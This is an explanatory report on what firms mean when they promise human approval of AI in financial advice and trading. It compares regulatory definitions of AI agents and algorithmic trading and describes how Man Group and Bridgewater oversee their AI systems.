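# Human-in-the-loop commitments for AI in financial advice and investment management

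## What does a promise of human approval cover?

An approval commitment is an investment firm's promise to clients, regulators or its own staff that artificial intelligence (AI) will not trade or give advice without a person's approval. Asset managers, hedge funds, wealth advisers and brokers make such commitments, and often also say that their AI only assists with research. The usual name for the arrangement, "human in the loop", covers both a manager who reads the evidence and reaches a view and one who only clicks a button thirty times before the market opens.

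### From research to execution

In a fund, investors pool their money and a portfolio manager chooses what to own with it. The choice usually begins with an analyst, who reads company filings (the accounts and reports that listed companies must publish), estimates future profits, judges whether the shares are worth their price, and recommends buying, selling or holding them. The portfolio manager weighs the recommendation against the fund's other holdings, the risks they share, the fund's cash needs and its mandate (the agreed rules on what it may hold). The manager's portfolio decision covers both whether to buy or sell and how much. Someone then writes up the decision as an order, which names the security, the quantity and any limit on price. A trader executes the order in the market, and may split a large sale into pieces to avoid pushing the price down. Compliance officers check that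 all of this follows the law, the mandate and the firm's policies.

Larger firms put more people in the chain. *When AI Trades, Who Is Responsible?* (2026), an opinion post on the blog of the CFA Institute, a professional body for investment managers and analysts, describes the traditional model. In this model, portfolio managers propose trades, risk teams challenge the exposures, investment committees approve allocations, and compliance staff review activity afterwards. The firm can then say who approved any material trade, why, and on what assumptions.

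A wealth adviser bases investment decisions on the circumstances of individual clients. The US adviser Define Financial, for example, lists in its regulatory brochure the client's financial condition, goals, risk tolerance, income, need for ready cash and time horizon. An adviser with discretionary authority trades without asking the client each time, while other advisers recommend trades and wait for the client to agree. "A person's approval" may therefore mean the adviser's, the client's or both. Someone who trades through a broker without an adviser acts alone as analyst, portfolio manager and approver, and no professional need review the trade.

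Most of an investment firm's orders pass through an order management system, the software the firm uses to create, check, route and record its trades. According to the trading-software vendor TS Imagine, the system checks three things before an order reaches the market: whether the trade violates a regulatory restriction, whether it breaches the fund's mandate, and whether the account holds enough cash. These checks don't assess whether a permitted order is a good idea, so a sale based on a misread set of accounts can pass all of them.

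### Models, tools and loops

A large language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. It can summarise a document, answer questions about it or draft a recommendation, but it can also produce confident statements that are false. On its own, a model only returns text. Giving it tools means connecting it to other software that carries out its requests, such as fetching a filing, looking up an account balance or submitting an order. Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, a help page for the US broker's customers, says that an AI connected in this way can take actions on the customer's behalf "instead of just answering questions".

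What an AI system can do depends largely on the tools it is given. A research assistant is an AI system that finds, summarises or analyses information for a person and cannot itself place an order or contact a client. Manulife Investment Management's *Implementing AI for better investor outcomes* describes one such assistant, an in-house platform that filters and consolidates data for the firm's investment teams. An AI agent pursues a goal over several steps that it chooses itself, and some agents can act on accounts. Fully autonomous trading by generative AI, the type that produces new text or other content, was still rare in June 2026. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, found little evidence of it in its consultation report *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), but did find firms exploring agents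 that scan news, generate trading signals and prepare the instructions for execution.

"Human in the loop" means that a person must approve an output or action before it takes effect. With a "human on the loop", the system acts while a person monitors it and can stop it. For example, a program might rebalance a portfolio overnight while an employee watches for alerts. The Financial Stability Board defines human in the loop as "human approval of all decisions made by AI", and considers it suitable where accuracy matters more than speed. Under this definition, the AI makes the decisions and a person approves them, so a firm can comply without any person making a decision.

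That gap is worrying because of automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system without checking it enough. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the empirical studies and found that imperfect decision aids lead people to make errors of commission, where they follow a wrong recommendation, and errors of omission, where they overlook a problem the aid did not raise. The review also covers complacency, where people pay less attention to an automated task when other tasks compete for it. Experts showed complacency as well as novices, and simple practice did not eliminate it. These studies predate large language models, so they give a reason to expect the problem in an investment firm but don't measure its size there.

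### One sale and three promises

Suppose an $800 million equity fund, which invests in company shares, has 4% of its money in one manufacturer. That is $32 million, or 320,000 shares at $100 each. A language model reads the manufacturer's latest quarterly filing, reports that customers are taking longer to pay their bills, and suggests cutting the holding to 2.5% of the fund, or $20 million. This means selling 120,000 shares for $12 million. The portfolio manager approves the suggestion, and a trader sells the shares that afternoon.

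A firm might promise its investors that the AI cannot trade, that a person approves each trade, or that a person makes the decision. A firm can keep one of these promises and break another, though people often confuse them.

A promise that the AI cannot trade is a claim about permissions. In the example, it holds if the model can read filings and see the fund's positions but cannot access the order management system. According to Finance Magnates' *Interactive Brokers Opens Accounts to Claude*, the broker IG Australia set up its connection to ChatGPT this way in May 2026, so the AI could see a client's positions but could not place trades. The promise is easy to verify because an engineer can inspect the permissions. It is also narrow, because a firm could keep it without any person approving trades, by passing the model's suggestions to an ordinary program that turns each one into an order.

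A promise that a person approves each trade concerns procedure and still lets the AI do much of the other work. On the standard setting of Interactive Brokers' *AI That Understands Your Portfolio*, a service that links a client's own AI assistant to a brokerage account, the assistant can prepare a trade instruction, but the client reviews and submits every order. Good Money Guide's *Interactive Brokers connects client portfolios to Claude in AI trading push* reported that the broker stressed at the launch on 1 June 2026 that AI could not place trades automatically. The broker has since added an optional mode in which eligible clients set criteria in advance and the assistant trades within them without asking the client to confirm each order.

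To keep a promise that a person makes the decision, the firm must have someone judge whether the fund should own less of this manufacturer, and how much less. That person must be able to reach a different answer from the model's.

Suppose the model has misread the filing. The manufacturer bought a smaller company during the quarter and took over its unpaid bills, so the total jumped. The manufacturer's own customers are paying as promptly as before, and a note to the accounts explains the change. The portfolio manager has thirty suggestions to clear, reads a two-sentence summary of this one, finds it plausible and approves it after twenty seconds. The order management system confirms that the fund owns the shares and that a smaller holding breaks no rule. The model could not place orders, so the AI did not trade, and a named manager approved and released the sale. Yet nobody at the firm judged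 that the company's prospects had worsened, or that 2.5% was the right size for the holding. The manager would have approved 3% or 1% if the model had suggested it.

However, agreeing with the model does not prove that a manager failed to exercise judgement. If the model is good, careful reviewers will agree with it most of the time. A different manager might open a filing, check the figures, consider the rest of the fund and conclude that the model is right. That manager has made a decision, but the approval log has the same entry as it does for the approval that took twenty seconds. Judgement can also be partial. A manager may think hard about whether to sell but accept the 2.5% figure without question, although the amount is a large part of the decision in a $12 million trade.

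Requiring approval for a model's suggestions also does not guard against its errors of omission. Suppose the fund owns sixty companies and the model reads all sixty filings but raises a concern about only one. A manager who reviews only that suggestion has in effect let the model decide to leave the other fifty-nine holdings alone. No approval log will show those decisions, because nobody had to approve them.

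A firm can also keep a promise that people make the investment decisions while breaking a promise that AI will not trade. A manager might read the filing, decide to sell 120,000 shares and instruct an AI agent to sell them gradually over the afternoon. A ban on trading by AI is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient to ensure human judgement in investment decisions, though it does limit the damage a faulty system can do by itself.

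One reply is that people make the decision earlier, when they design the system. The CFA Institute post argues that for systems that act without approval, the critical decision is the design, including the system's limits and the rules for referring a case to a person, and that whoever designs and approves the system is accountable. A committee could adopt a rule that the fund trims any holding by 1.5 percentage points when customers' unpaid bills pass some threshold. People would have decided on the rule, and the firm would remain responsible for the results, but nobody would have decided on the particular sale. An investor who had read that a person makes every investment decision would have reason to feel misled. The same post warns of drift, in which staff begin to treat outputs as "presumptively correct" and authority passes to the system without anyone choosing this.

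The Financial Stability Board calls human oversight meaningful only when people have "sufficient ability, authority, and incentive to intervene". It lists the belief that human involvement ensures effective oversight as one of the misconceptions that weaken oversight. For the portfolio manager, ability means having access to the filing and enough time to read it, and authority means being free to reject the sale or change its size. Incentive is probably the hardest to supply, since a manager who overrules the model and turns out to be wrong may be blamed more than one who went along with it.

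### Where the promises appear and why firms make them

Approval commitments appear in several kinds of document, and which promise a firm has made often depends on the wording. Some are in internal policies. The Financial Stability Board suggests that a board could list prohibited uses of AI, such as fully automated decisions in critical business areas. Others are in client disclosures. InvestmentNews' *Using AI carries specific risks for financial advice firms, warns Merrill* reports that Merrill's brochure on file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) refers to the need for "supervision and oversight", which does not amount to any of the three promises. Product terms tend to be more exact about who triggers an action. Public statements can go furthest. In HSBC Asset Management's *AI won’t pick your stocks* (2026), for example, the managers of one strategy want AI to "stay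 well clear of portfolio decisions".

The companies that supply the models also set terms. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which binds users of its Claude models, requires a qualified person to "meaningfully review" a personalised recommendation to buy, sell or hold a specific investment before it reaches an individual who might rely on it. The reviewer must have the authority to change the recommendation and remains responsible for it. This rule comes close to a promise that a person makes the decision, but it is aimed at advice to individuals, so it fits a wealth adviser's client better than an $800 million fund.

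One reason for these commitments is legal. US investment advisers owe their clients a duty of care, and the law firm Proskauer, in *Risk #3* (2026), expects SEC examiners to ask whether an adviser understood, tested and supervised its AI tools and described them accurately to clients. The firm advises that investment staff be able to explain a tool's role in more detail than "the model likes this stock". *Agentic AI in Retail Investing* (2025), by the law firm Debevoise, describes the use of AI agents without meaningful human review as a significant regulatory risk under existing rules.

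Kitces and Henry-Moreland (2026) report in *Survey shows that clients don't mind (disclosed) advisor AI use* that clients accept an adviser's use of AI if they know about it and can still talk to a human. Being able to call a human is a weaker safeguard than having one review the advice, so Printz (2026), in *Money machines*, urges investors to ask who reviews AI recommendations, who makes the final decision and who is accountable. Vendors have noticed the demand for human involvement. In Greenberg (2026), *Agentic AI moves advisory firms beyond the chatbot, executives say*, wealth-technology executives say human-in-the-loop oversight will help separate winning firms from laggards. Schwab (2026), in *4 questions to help advisors avoid AI tools with risky embedded flaws*, objects that "human in the loop" has become an increasingly vague catchphrase that AI providers use as a verbal safety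 net.

An approval step also determines who is responsible for a mistake. Interactive Brokers tells clients that they are responsible for carefully reviewing each instruction their AI prepares, and for every order their account submits. A client who approves a bad trade bears the loss whether or not they read the instruction first.

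## When does an analytical tool become an agent?

An investment firm that promises its AI "only assists with research" needs a way to tell a research assistant from an agent. Regulators have published several relevant definitions, but these disagree, so the same system can be an agent under one and an ordinary tool under another. Two recent definitions come from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokerage firms, and from a review for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). The European Union's definition of algorithmic trading is much older and does not mention AI.

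### FINRA's definition and six types

FINRA first discussed the risks of AI agents in its annual oversight report of 9 December 2025, according to Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). Brokers and advisers were by then experimenting with tools that plan and carry out tasks across several systems, according to InvestmentNews's *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback* (2026). In January 2026, Greg Ruppert, FINRA's chief regulatory operations officer, gave a fuller definition in *Emerging Trend in GenAI*. He describes AI agents as systems or programs that can complete tasks "autonomously, without human intervention", and can plan, make decisions and act towards a goal "without predefined rules or logic programming".

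Ruppert's definition of an AI agent excludes programs that follow predefined rules, a much older kind of software. A program that sells a holding whenever its price falls by 10% acts without anyone's help, but it is not an AI agent under this definition because a programmer wrote the rule.

FINRA's staff had spoken to numerous member firms about their use of agents, and Ruppert lists six types that the industry was beginning to explore:

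- Conversational agents work out what a user wants from text or speech, carry out tasks, and answer by combining information from several systems.
- Software development agents write, test and debug code and manage the infrastructure it runs on.
- Fraud detection and prevention agents analyse data and run routine fraud checks.
- Trade and AML (anti-money-laundering) surveillance agents monitor alerts and trading for market manipulation, insider trading and other prohibited practices.
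- Process automation and optimisation agents run and adapt business workflows, making decisions within defined parameters.
- Trade execution agents analyse market conditions, generate trading strategies and execute transactions.

The list sorts agents by the job they do, so an assistant that answers a portfolio manager's questions has the same label as a system that sells the fund's shares. A fault in the trading system can produce a wrong trade, while a fault in the assistant produces a wrong answer that someone may or may not act on. A firm that tells investors it "uses AI agents" therefore tells them almost nothing about whether AI trades. Ruppert offers the list to help establish common terminology, not to settle such questions, and the post creates no new legal requirements.

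Ruppert's definition also fits awkwardly with the list. Read strictly, "without human intervention" excludes any system that waits for a person's approval, yet Ruppert describes trade execution agents as operating with "varying levels of human oversight". According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and benchmarks, most AI agents are not fully autonomous, so the strict reading would exclude them too. A more workable reading is that an agent can complete a task unaided, whether or not the firm lets it. Under this reading, a system is still an agent if an approval step limits what it does.

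FINRA's later wording supports this reading. Almazora (2026), in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*, quotes the oversight report that FINRA published on 7 December 2026. In that report, FINRA warns of agents that complete "single or multistep tasks with minimal or no human validation", whatever their use. Such a task can have a single step and need not involve trading. One practice FINRA suggests is giving agents no access to trading, payment or account-modification systems, so it still uses the term "agent" for systems that cannot trade.

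### Five levels of autonomy

The UK review, *AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026), uses a five-level scale instead of a yes-or-no answer. It names each level after the role that remains for the human: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. Sheldon Mills, who led the review for the FCA's board, took the levels from Feng, McDonald and Zhang's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025).

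Feng and colleagues at the University of Washington broadly define an agent as any software system that includes an AI model and takes actions in some environment, and they count fetching information from a website as an action. They define an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its designers intend it to run without its user's involvement. They distinguish this from agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, which depends on the agent's tools. For example, an agent that can only use a calculator but processes figures all day without supervision has more autonomy and less agency than one that has many tools but keeps asking its user for feedback.

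Designers can therefore choose an agent's autonomy separately from its abilities. Feng and colleagues illustrate this by describing one agent at all five levels of autonomy. The agent can browse the web, run code and write documents, and its user always asks for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. The table shows their illustration alongside Mills's examples from retail finance.

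| Human's role | Mills's example | The research agent in Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | AI summarises product terms | The user plans the work; the agent suggests searches and summarises reports on request |
| Collaborator | AI compares savings products with the user's input | The agent drafts a plan and the user edits it; they divide the tasks, and the user can take over the agent's share |
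| Consultant | AI builds a plan for switching products and asks for preferences | The agent leads; the user comments and asks for changes but cannot take control |
| Approver | AI prepares an application or transfer for approval | The agent picks its own sources and data; it asks only for logins and for confirmation of the report's format |
| Observer | AI executes approved actions and logs them | The agent writes the whole report alone; the user can read the logs or switch it off |

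The agent does research with the same tools at every level of autonomy, but the user's role changes. A user acting as an operator decides what to read and which data to trust, whereas with a user who is only an observer, nobody makes any choice between asking the question and receiving the finished report. A firm that describes its AI as a research tool has therefore not specified the AI's level of autonomy.

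The names of the levels can also mislead. *Defining AI Agents* sets out two scales that use the word "consultant" differently. In the earlier one, which Morris and colleagues proposed in 2023, the AI is the consultant and contributes only when a person calls on it. In the newer one, by Feng and colleagues, the human is the consultant and the AI leads. The UK review is inconsistent. In its executive summary, the AI compares options and makes recommendations while the human decides, but in its later explanation, the AI leads and the human gives guidance. An adviser who reports using AI "at consultant level" could mean that either the human or the AI is in charge.

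Scales of this kind are older than AI agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which adopts the same five levels for agents that companies build for their own use, traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely. It also cites the levels of driving automation as proof that regulation can be based on such a scale. However, it is harder for an outside observer to tell how much of an investment memo a person shaped than whether a driver is steering.

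Feng and colleagues propose a test for assigning an agent's autonomy level. An evaluator runs the agent alone on a set of tasks and places it at the observer level if it reaches a chosen success rate. If it falls short, the evaluator adds approvals and rejections, then fuller feedback, until the agent succeeds. The amount of help it needed determines its level. This test seems to conflict with their claim that autonomy is independent of capability. A better model needs less help to pass, so a firm could raise an agent's measured autonomy by upgrading the model without redesigning anything else.

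Mills also complains that the term "agentic" is "applied loosely" and is losing its precise meaning. Some systems labelled agentic, including older rules-based workflows, have little autonomy. For Mills, an agentic system works out its own approach, selects its own tools and determines when to involve a person. A simple script could download each new company filing at seven in the morning, send it to a language model with a fixed question and email the answer to a portfolio manager. Nobody prompts the script on the day, and a vendor might well sell it as an agent, but it doesn't meet Mills's definition because an engineer chose every step.

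Loose labelling makes adoption figures hard to interpret. Mills reports that more than half of industry respondents are piloting or deploying agentic AI, mostly in limited uses and under human oversight. Some of those firms may be running scripts like the one above. The figures can also be too low, because a firm that wants to sound cautious can call a system that plans its own work a "research assistant".

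### The EU test for algorithmic trading

The EU's Markets in Financial Instruments Directive (MiFID II) defines algorithmic trading by the software's role in handling an order, not by its reasoning. Article 4(1)(39), which the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) reproduces in *Article 4 Definitions*, covers trading in which a computer algorithm "automatically determines individual parameters of orders" with "limited or no human intervention". These parameters include whether to start the order, its timing, price and quantity, and how to manage it after submission. The definition excludes systems that only route orders to exchanges, confirm them or process completed trades.

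A supporting regulation explains what "limited or no human intervention" means. Under the UK version, in Better Regulation's *Article 18 Algorithmic trading*, an automated system meets this test if it makes decisions at any stage of initiating, generating, routing or executing orders, even if a person acts at another stage. The UK has also kept the directive's main definition, almost word for word, in the FCA's glossary entry *algorithmic trading*.

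Systems that only produce signals get different treatment. A signal is an indication that a trade may be worth making, such as an alert that a manufacturer's customers are paying late. ESMA's *Algorithmic trading*, an answer published in 2017, states that algorithms which "only serve to inform a trader" of an opportunity do not amount to algorithmic trading, provided the execution is not algorithmic either. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) repeats this position and explains that such an algorithm does not determine any of the order's parameters.

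The same briefing narrows the exception. ESMA's examples of algorithmic trading include signal-based and machine-learning strategies that are not directly involved in execution but influence "algorithmic trade decision-making and parameter determination". The two statements are compatible if the exception covers alerts sent to a trader, who then decides what to do, but not alerts that another program turns into orders. On that reading, a firm that connects its language model to such a program is engaged in algorithmic trading, even if the model itself cannot trade.

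Human approval is the more contentious point. ESMA rejects the argument, which it acknowledges some firms may make, that they fall outside the definition of algorithmic trading because a trader must authorise each order before it is sent. It reasons that the authorisation "does not negate the fact" that an algorithm set the order's parameters. On ESMA's reading, trading falls outside the definition only if people intervene in setting all of the parameters. The futures industry's trade association had taken a different view. In a diagram of trading arrangements, FIA (2022) treated several as non-algorithmic because a person at the client stood between the algorithm and the trading venue, so the algorithm itself submitted no orders.

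ESMA's argument is stronger, though not conclusive. The European Commission's technical standards on algorithmic trading exempt algorithms from testing if they only make investment decisions and generate orders that people execute manually. If human execution always took an order outside the rules, this exemption would have little purpose. But the passage is a recital, which explains the rules without imposing any, and ESMA (2026) describes its briefing as non-binding. The law firm CMS, in *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, reads the briefing as covering trades that a person approves, but finds it unclear how some of it would work when one firm generates an order and another executes it.

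The definition of algorithmic trading covers much trading that doesn't involve language models. ESMA includes programs that automatically split a large order into smaller pieces, and notes that professional trading without algorithms is now the exception. A portfolio manager who decides on a sale unaided is still engaged in algorithmic trading if they use a standard program to spread the sale over the afternoon.

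### Steps, access and terms

These definitions disagree partly because they combine three separate tests: who chooses the steps, what the system can access or act on, and who sets the order's terms.

Under the steps test, a system is a tool if a person or a fixed script dictates each step from goal to result, and an agent if it works out for itself what to read, calculate and do next. Ruppert's phrase about predefined rules and Mills's account of genuinely agentic systems both rest mainly on this test. It captures what is new about language models, but a firm cannot apply it by looking at the output, because a script and an agent can produce identical memos.

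The access test is based on the system's connections and permissions. It distinguishes a model that can open a public filing from one that can see the fund's positions, and both from one that can write an order. Feng and colleagues treat access as a matter of agency and leave it out of their five levels. For an investor worried about a sudden unauthorised sale, the access test is the most useful of the tests and the easiest to check. It does not measure how much the system influences a person who can trade.

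The terms test comes from MiFID II and concerns who decides whether to trade, in which security, how much, at what price and when. It applies equally to a language model, a spreadsheet or a forty-line program. Mills similarly argues that a system's regulatory significance depends on what it may do, how much it decides for itself and at what point a human gives approval. But choosing terms is different from approving them. If a manager accepts a system's proposal to sell 120,000 shares, the system has still chosen the quantity.

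### Four versions of the manufacturer sale

The sale of the manufacturer's shares can show how a system may meet some of the tests but not others. In the simplest case, the portfolio manager asks a model to summarise the quarterly filing. In another, the system detects the rise in unpaid bills without being prompted and recommends cutting the holding to 2.5% of the fund. A more capable system also prepares a staged order to sell 120,000 shares, which cannot reach the market until the manager releases it. Finally, the firm might give the system standing permission, meaning advance approval for a class of actions, to sell up to $12 million of any one holding in a day without further approval.

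| Version | Who chooses the steps? | What can the system touch? | Who fixes the order's terms? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary on request | The manager | The filing | The manager, if an order follows |
| Unprompted sell recommendation | The system, unless it follows a fixed script | Filings and the fund's positions | The manager, perhaps by copying the system's figures |
| Staged order | The system, unless it follows a fixed script | Filings, positions and unreleased orders | The system, unless the manager changes them |
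| Execution within limits | The system, unless it follows a fixed script | Filings, positions and live orders | The system, inside limits that people set |

A model that only summarizes a document for a manager is easy to classify as a tool. The manager is an operator on the five-level scale, and nothing the model does determines a trade order. FINRA's terms leave a little doubt, because its latest warning covers agents that complete a single task, and a conversational agent may do no more than retrieve information and reply. But a model that turns one document into one summary does not plan anything, so calling it an agent would stretch Ruppert's definition.

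Whether the unprompted recommendation comes from a tool or an agent depends on how the engineers built the system. The morning script would count as a tool under the steps test because it treats every filing identically. A system that monitors sixty companies, chooses which changes to investigate and opens further documents to do so is an agent, although the manager sees the same message either way. The case does not fit neatly on Mills's scale. The AI leads the work, as it does when the human is a consultant, but the manager then makes and carries out the trading decision alone.

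ESMA's guidance on signals does not address a manager who copies a system's recommendation into an order. A message that the manufacturer's customers are paying late only informs the manager of a possible trade, whereas "sell 120,000 shares" also gives the direction and quantity. If the manager types that number into an order, a person has formally determined the parameter, even though the number came from the system. ESMA excludes alerts on the grounds that the algorithm determines no parameters, which fits this case poorly. If the same message went to a client, MiFID II's definition of investment advice would also become relevant. According to ESMA's text of Article 4, that definition covers a personal recommendation to a client about a transaction, whether or not the client asked for it.

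The definitions conflict over the staged order. The system cannot trade by itself, and the manager can refuse, so the firm can truthfully say that a person approves every trade. On the five-level scale, the manager is an approver, which corresponds to the second-highest level of autonomy for the system. ESMA would call the result algorithmic trading because the system set the quantity and price, while the reading in FIA's diagram would exclude it because a person stands between the algorithm and the market. Under the steps test, the system might not be an agent, since a fixed script can turn recommendations into staged orders.

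Feng and colleagues doubt that an approval step always reduces risk much. In an example about agents that earn money, they say that an approver-level agent that needs only "a simple approval" from its user has similar risks to an agent that needs none. They leave open how designers can keep users engaged enough to avoid "meaningless rubber stamping". They also consider the approver level best suited to large numbers of low-stakes decisions, unlike a $12 million sale.

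Executing trades within limits is algorithmic trading under MiFID II, and a system that does so is a trade execution agent under FINRA's typology if it plans its own actions. Its place on the five-level scale differs between versions of the scale. Mills puts systems that act continuously within preset boundaries at the observer level. Feng and colleagues define an observer as someone who can only read the logs and use an emergency off-switch, and they put an agent that needs its user's sign-off for specified actions at the approver level. If the system sells $12 million of shares unprompted but must ask before selling $13 million, its user is arguably an observer of the smaller sale and an approver of the larger one. A single label for the whole system would leave out the limit, which is the detail investors most need to know.

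### A research agent that cannot trade

The sharpest disagreement is over a system that plans its own research but has no connection to trading. Suppose the portfolio manager asks whether the manufacturer's finances have worsened. The system fetches the nine most recent filings, calculates how long customers take to pay, searches the news about the largest customers, drops two lines of enquiry that look unpromising and opens a third. An hour later it delivers a five-page memo that recommends cutting the holding to 2.5%. It can read documents and run calculations, but it has no access to the order management system.

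The system is an agent under Ruppert's definition because it plans, decides and acts without predefined rules, and under Mills's because it chooses its own approach and tools. It is also an agent for Feng and colleagues, who use a similar research task as an example. Its level depends on how often it consults the manager along the way. If it only delivers the memo at the end, the manager is an observer of the research, even if they then consider the trade carefully. Under MiFID II, however, the system is not engaged in algorithmic trading as long as it only informs the manager and the firm does not execute the sale by algorithm.

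An AI system that plans its own work but cannot place an order or contact a client is both a research assistant and an agent. A firm that says of this system "our AI is a research assistant, not an agent" would be wrong, though it could truthfully promise that the AI cannot trade.

There is a good case for treating the access test as decisive anyway. A mistaken memo cannot execute a trade, so a person has time to question it before any money moves. An agent with trading permissions can act on the same mistake and complete a sale within seconds. Regulators who want to prevent disorderly markets have reason to concentrate on systems that shape orders.

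The case is weaker when the promise is that a person makes the investment decision. A research agent makes many small choices before the manager sees anything, such as which periods to compare, which customers to look up and which line of enquiry to drop. If the agent compared the totals for unpaid bills but never opened the note about the acquisition, its memo could be wrong despite being clear and well sourced. A manager who asked for a summary of the filing would at least know which document the model had read, but one who reads the agent's memo may not know what the agent skipped. Ruppert warns that complicated, multi-step reasoning can make an agent's outcomes difficult to trace or explain, and this holds whether or not the agent can trade.

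An agent's access can also change quickly. Feng and colleagues propose that independent bodies certify the maximum autonomy at which an agent may operate, and that developers renew the certificate whenever the agent's tools or environment change. For example, an engineer might connect the research agent to the order management system so that it can check the fund's current holdings. If the connection also allows it to create orders, the agent can now stage the sale that it used to recommend, even though its model and instructions haven't changed.

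## What do investment firms say their AI may do?

Most investment firms that describe their AI say people oversee it, but they differ in what those people approve. At the hedge fund manager Man Group, a committee approves trading strategies that AI agents devise. Bridgewater, another hedge fund manager, reportedly requires portfolio managers to sign off on the trades one system suggests, while machine learning runs much of a separate $2 billion fund. At the US wealth adviser Arca, software prevents AI agents from moving clients' money. The table compares these arrangements with those at the hedge fund manager D.E. Shaw.

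| Firm and system | What the AI does | What people approve or control | Kind of limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man Group, AlphaGPT | Devises, codes and tests trading signals | A committee approves each signal before it trades | Procedure |
| Man Group, research agents | Sift information for portfolio managers | People stay "in the loop", at an unstated point | Unstated |
| Bridgewater, trade suggestions | Suggests trades | A portfolio manager signs off on each one | Apparently technical |
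| Bridgewater, machine-learning fund | Forms ideas, tests them and executes trades | People control risk and have a kill switch | Part procedure, part technical |
| D.E. Shaw, internal tools | Varies by trading desk | A central team logs prompts and enforces rules on model use | Policy, backed by logs |
| Arca, client agents | Analyse clients' finances and propose actions | An adviser makes every trade and transfer | Technical |

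### Man Group's committee

Man Group manages more than $225 billion, according to FIA's *Man Group's Forterre* (2026), which reports a conference talk by Antoine Forterre, the firm's finance and operations chief. The firm's discretionary portfolio managers choose each investment themselves, while its systematic managers design rules that a computer follows.

Man Numeric, Man Group's quantitative equity unit, built AlphaGPT to mimic how its researchers develop new signals, according to Bloomberg Law's *Man Group Says Agentic AI Is Now Devising Quant Trading Signals* (2025). In systematic investing, a signal is usually a rule that scores many securities at once, for example by how quickly each company's customers pay. AlphaGPT searches data for an idea, writes the code for it and runs a backtest, which calculates what the rule would have earned in the past.

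Ziang Fang, a senior portfolio manager at Man Numeric, described the system's controls in AI Street's *Inside Man Group’s AlphaGPT*. The system must state its hypothesis and an economic reason for it before the backtest. Neither AI nor a human researcher may reverse a signal after seeing the results. The agents log a reason for each choice, people review every step, and developers read the code line by line. If a signal meets the investment committee's thresholds, it goes into live trading, where monitoring tools compare its performance with the research.

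Nobody in this account approves individual trades, so a signal based on unpaid bills could be wrong about the manufacturer's acquisition in the same way the language model was. However, the committee approves code that people have read. From Fang's description, the language model appears to finish its work before trading begins, and a fixed rule then takes over.

Gary Collier, Man Group's chief technology officer, said on Bloomberg's *Odd Lots* podcast in July 2026 that 15 or 20 AI-originated models had passed every stage and that the committee had judged them fit to trade clients' assets (The Transcript Desk, *One of the World's Largest Hedge Funds on Its 86x Growth*). A year earlier, Fang had spoken of several dozen signals approved for live trading, according to Hedgeweek. The two figures may count different things, since one model can combine several signals. The number of proposals the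 committee turned down would be better evidence of how strict it is, but Collier didn't give it.

Collier also said that Man Group never wants to explain a trade with "The AI did it". The agent therefore names each hypothesis and describes it in plain English before writing any code. The committee can then question the hypothesis, and a reason written before the backtest is better evidence than one written afterwards. But the agent also takes ideas from academic papers, many of which report which patterns made money in the past. Even a hypothesis written in advance can therefore be based on results that indicate how the backtest is likely to come out.

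On the discretionary side, agents do research for people who choose the investments. Tushara Fernando, the firm's head of data and AI, said on the same podcast that agents go through earnings reports, broker research and podcasts for a manager who may follow 50 companies. One agent transcribed a podcast on which a head of engineering at a large data-centre operator said suitable sites were becoming scarce. The portfolio manager was looking for bottlenecks in the AI industry and would not normally have had access to that person. In *Quants like Andrew Ang are making the case for AI agents*, Mannix (2026) reports a similar argument from quantitative investors, that agents can help human managers by analysing investments and risks at scale.

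Forterre said that agents also distil information about companies into a small set of key questions, and that this cuts analysis time by 80%, with "humans in the loop". Forterre did not say whether people spend the remaining time checking what the agents left out or only answering the questions they are given.

The phrase can also mean different things within one firm. Three weeks after Forterre's talk, Fernando said that the firm wants people who like to automate a process end to end and are happy not to be "in the weeds or in the loop". Fernando was talking about how technologists work, not about who approves investments. Collier was more exact about investments, telling a London conference that human committees still vet the strategies and that the AI's ideas are not part of a straight-through process, according to WatersTechnology's *Man Group sees alpha-generating strategies from agentic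 AI*.

### Different rules within Bridgewater and D.E. Shaw

Michael Sury, who teaches finance at the University of Texas at Austin, writes in *Keeping Humans in the Loop* that Bridgewater's dashboards "force portfolio manager sign-off on any suggested trades". This is a second-hand account, and Sury gives no source for it. If the description is right, the system has an approval gate, a point where the software holds a prepared order until a person decides on it.

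In 2024 Bridgewater started a $2 billion fund that uses machine learning for its decisions, and planned to include models from OpenAI and Anthropic (Fortune, *Bridgewater starts $2 billion fund that uses machine learning for decision-making*, 2024). The Wealth Advisor reported that AI would drive everything from forming ideas to executing trades. Greg Jensen, Bridgewater's co-chief investment officer, would supervise the fund. People would keep control of risk management and have a manual kill switch, which makes them humans on the loop.

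Nir Bar Dea, Bridgewater's chief executive, said in March 2025 that the fund was producing alpha "uncorrelated to what our humans do", as AI Street reported. Alpha is the part of an investment's return that comes from skill rather than the market's overall movement. This appeals to investors because a fund that makes different decisions from Bridgewater's other funds can spread their risk. It also gives the firm a commercial reason to leave the system alone, because the fund would start to resemble those run by people if managers often overruled it.

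The sign-off rule does not conflict with the machine-learning fund because they concern different systems. Whether a person approves every trade at Bridgewater therefore depends on which fund a client has bought. Bridgewater also has a research assistant, the Pocket Analyst Tool, which it describes as an automated analyst that completes hours of exploratory research in minutes.

Sury concludes more broadly that the funds getting AI right don't use language models to generate buy and sell signals autonomously. This is hard to reconcile with Man Group's own account. Sury says AlphaGPT drafts trade rationales and spots anomalies in data, but Fang and Collier describe systems that devise and code the signals. People approve those signals, so Sury is right that Man Group has kept a human in the loop, but the AI has a larger role than a junior researcher would.

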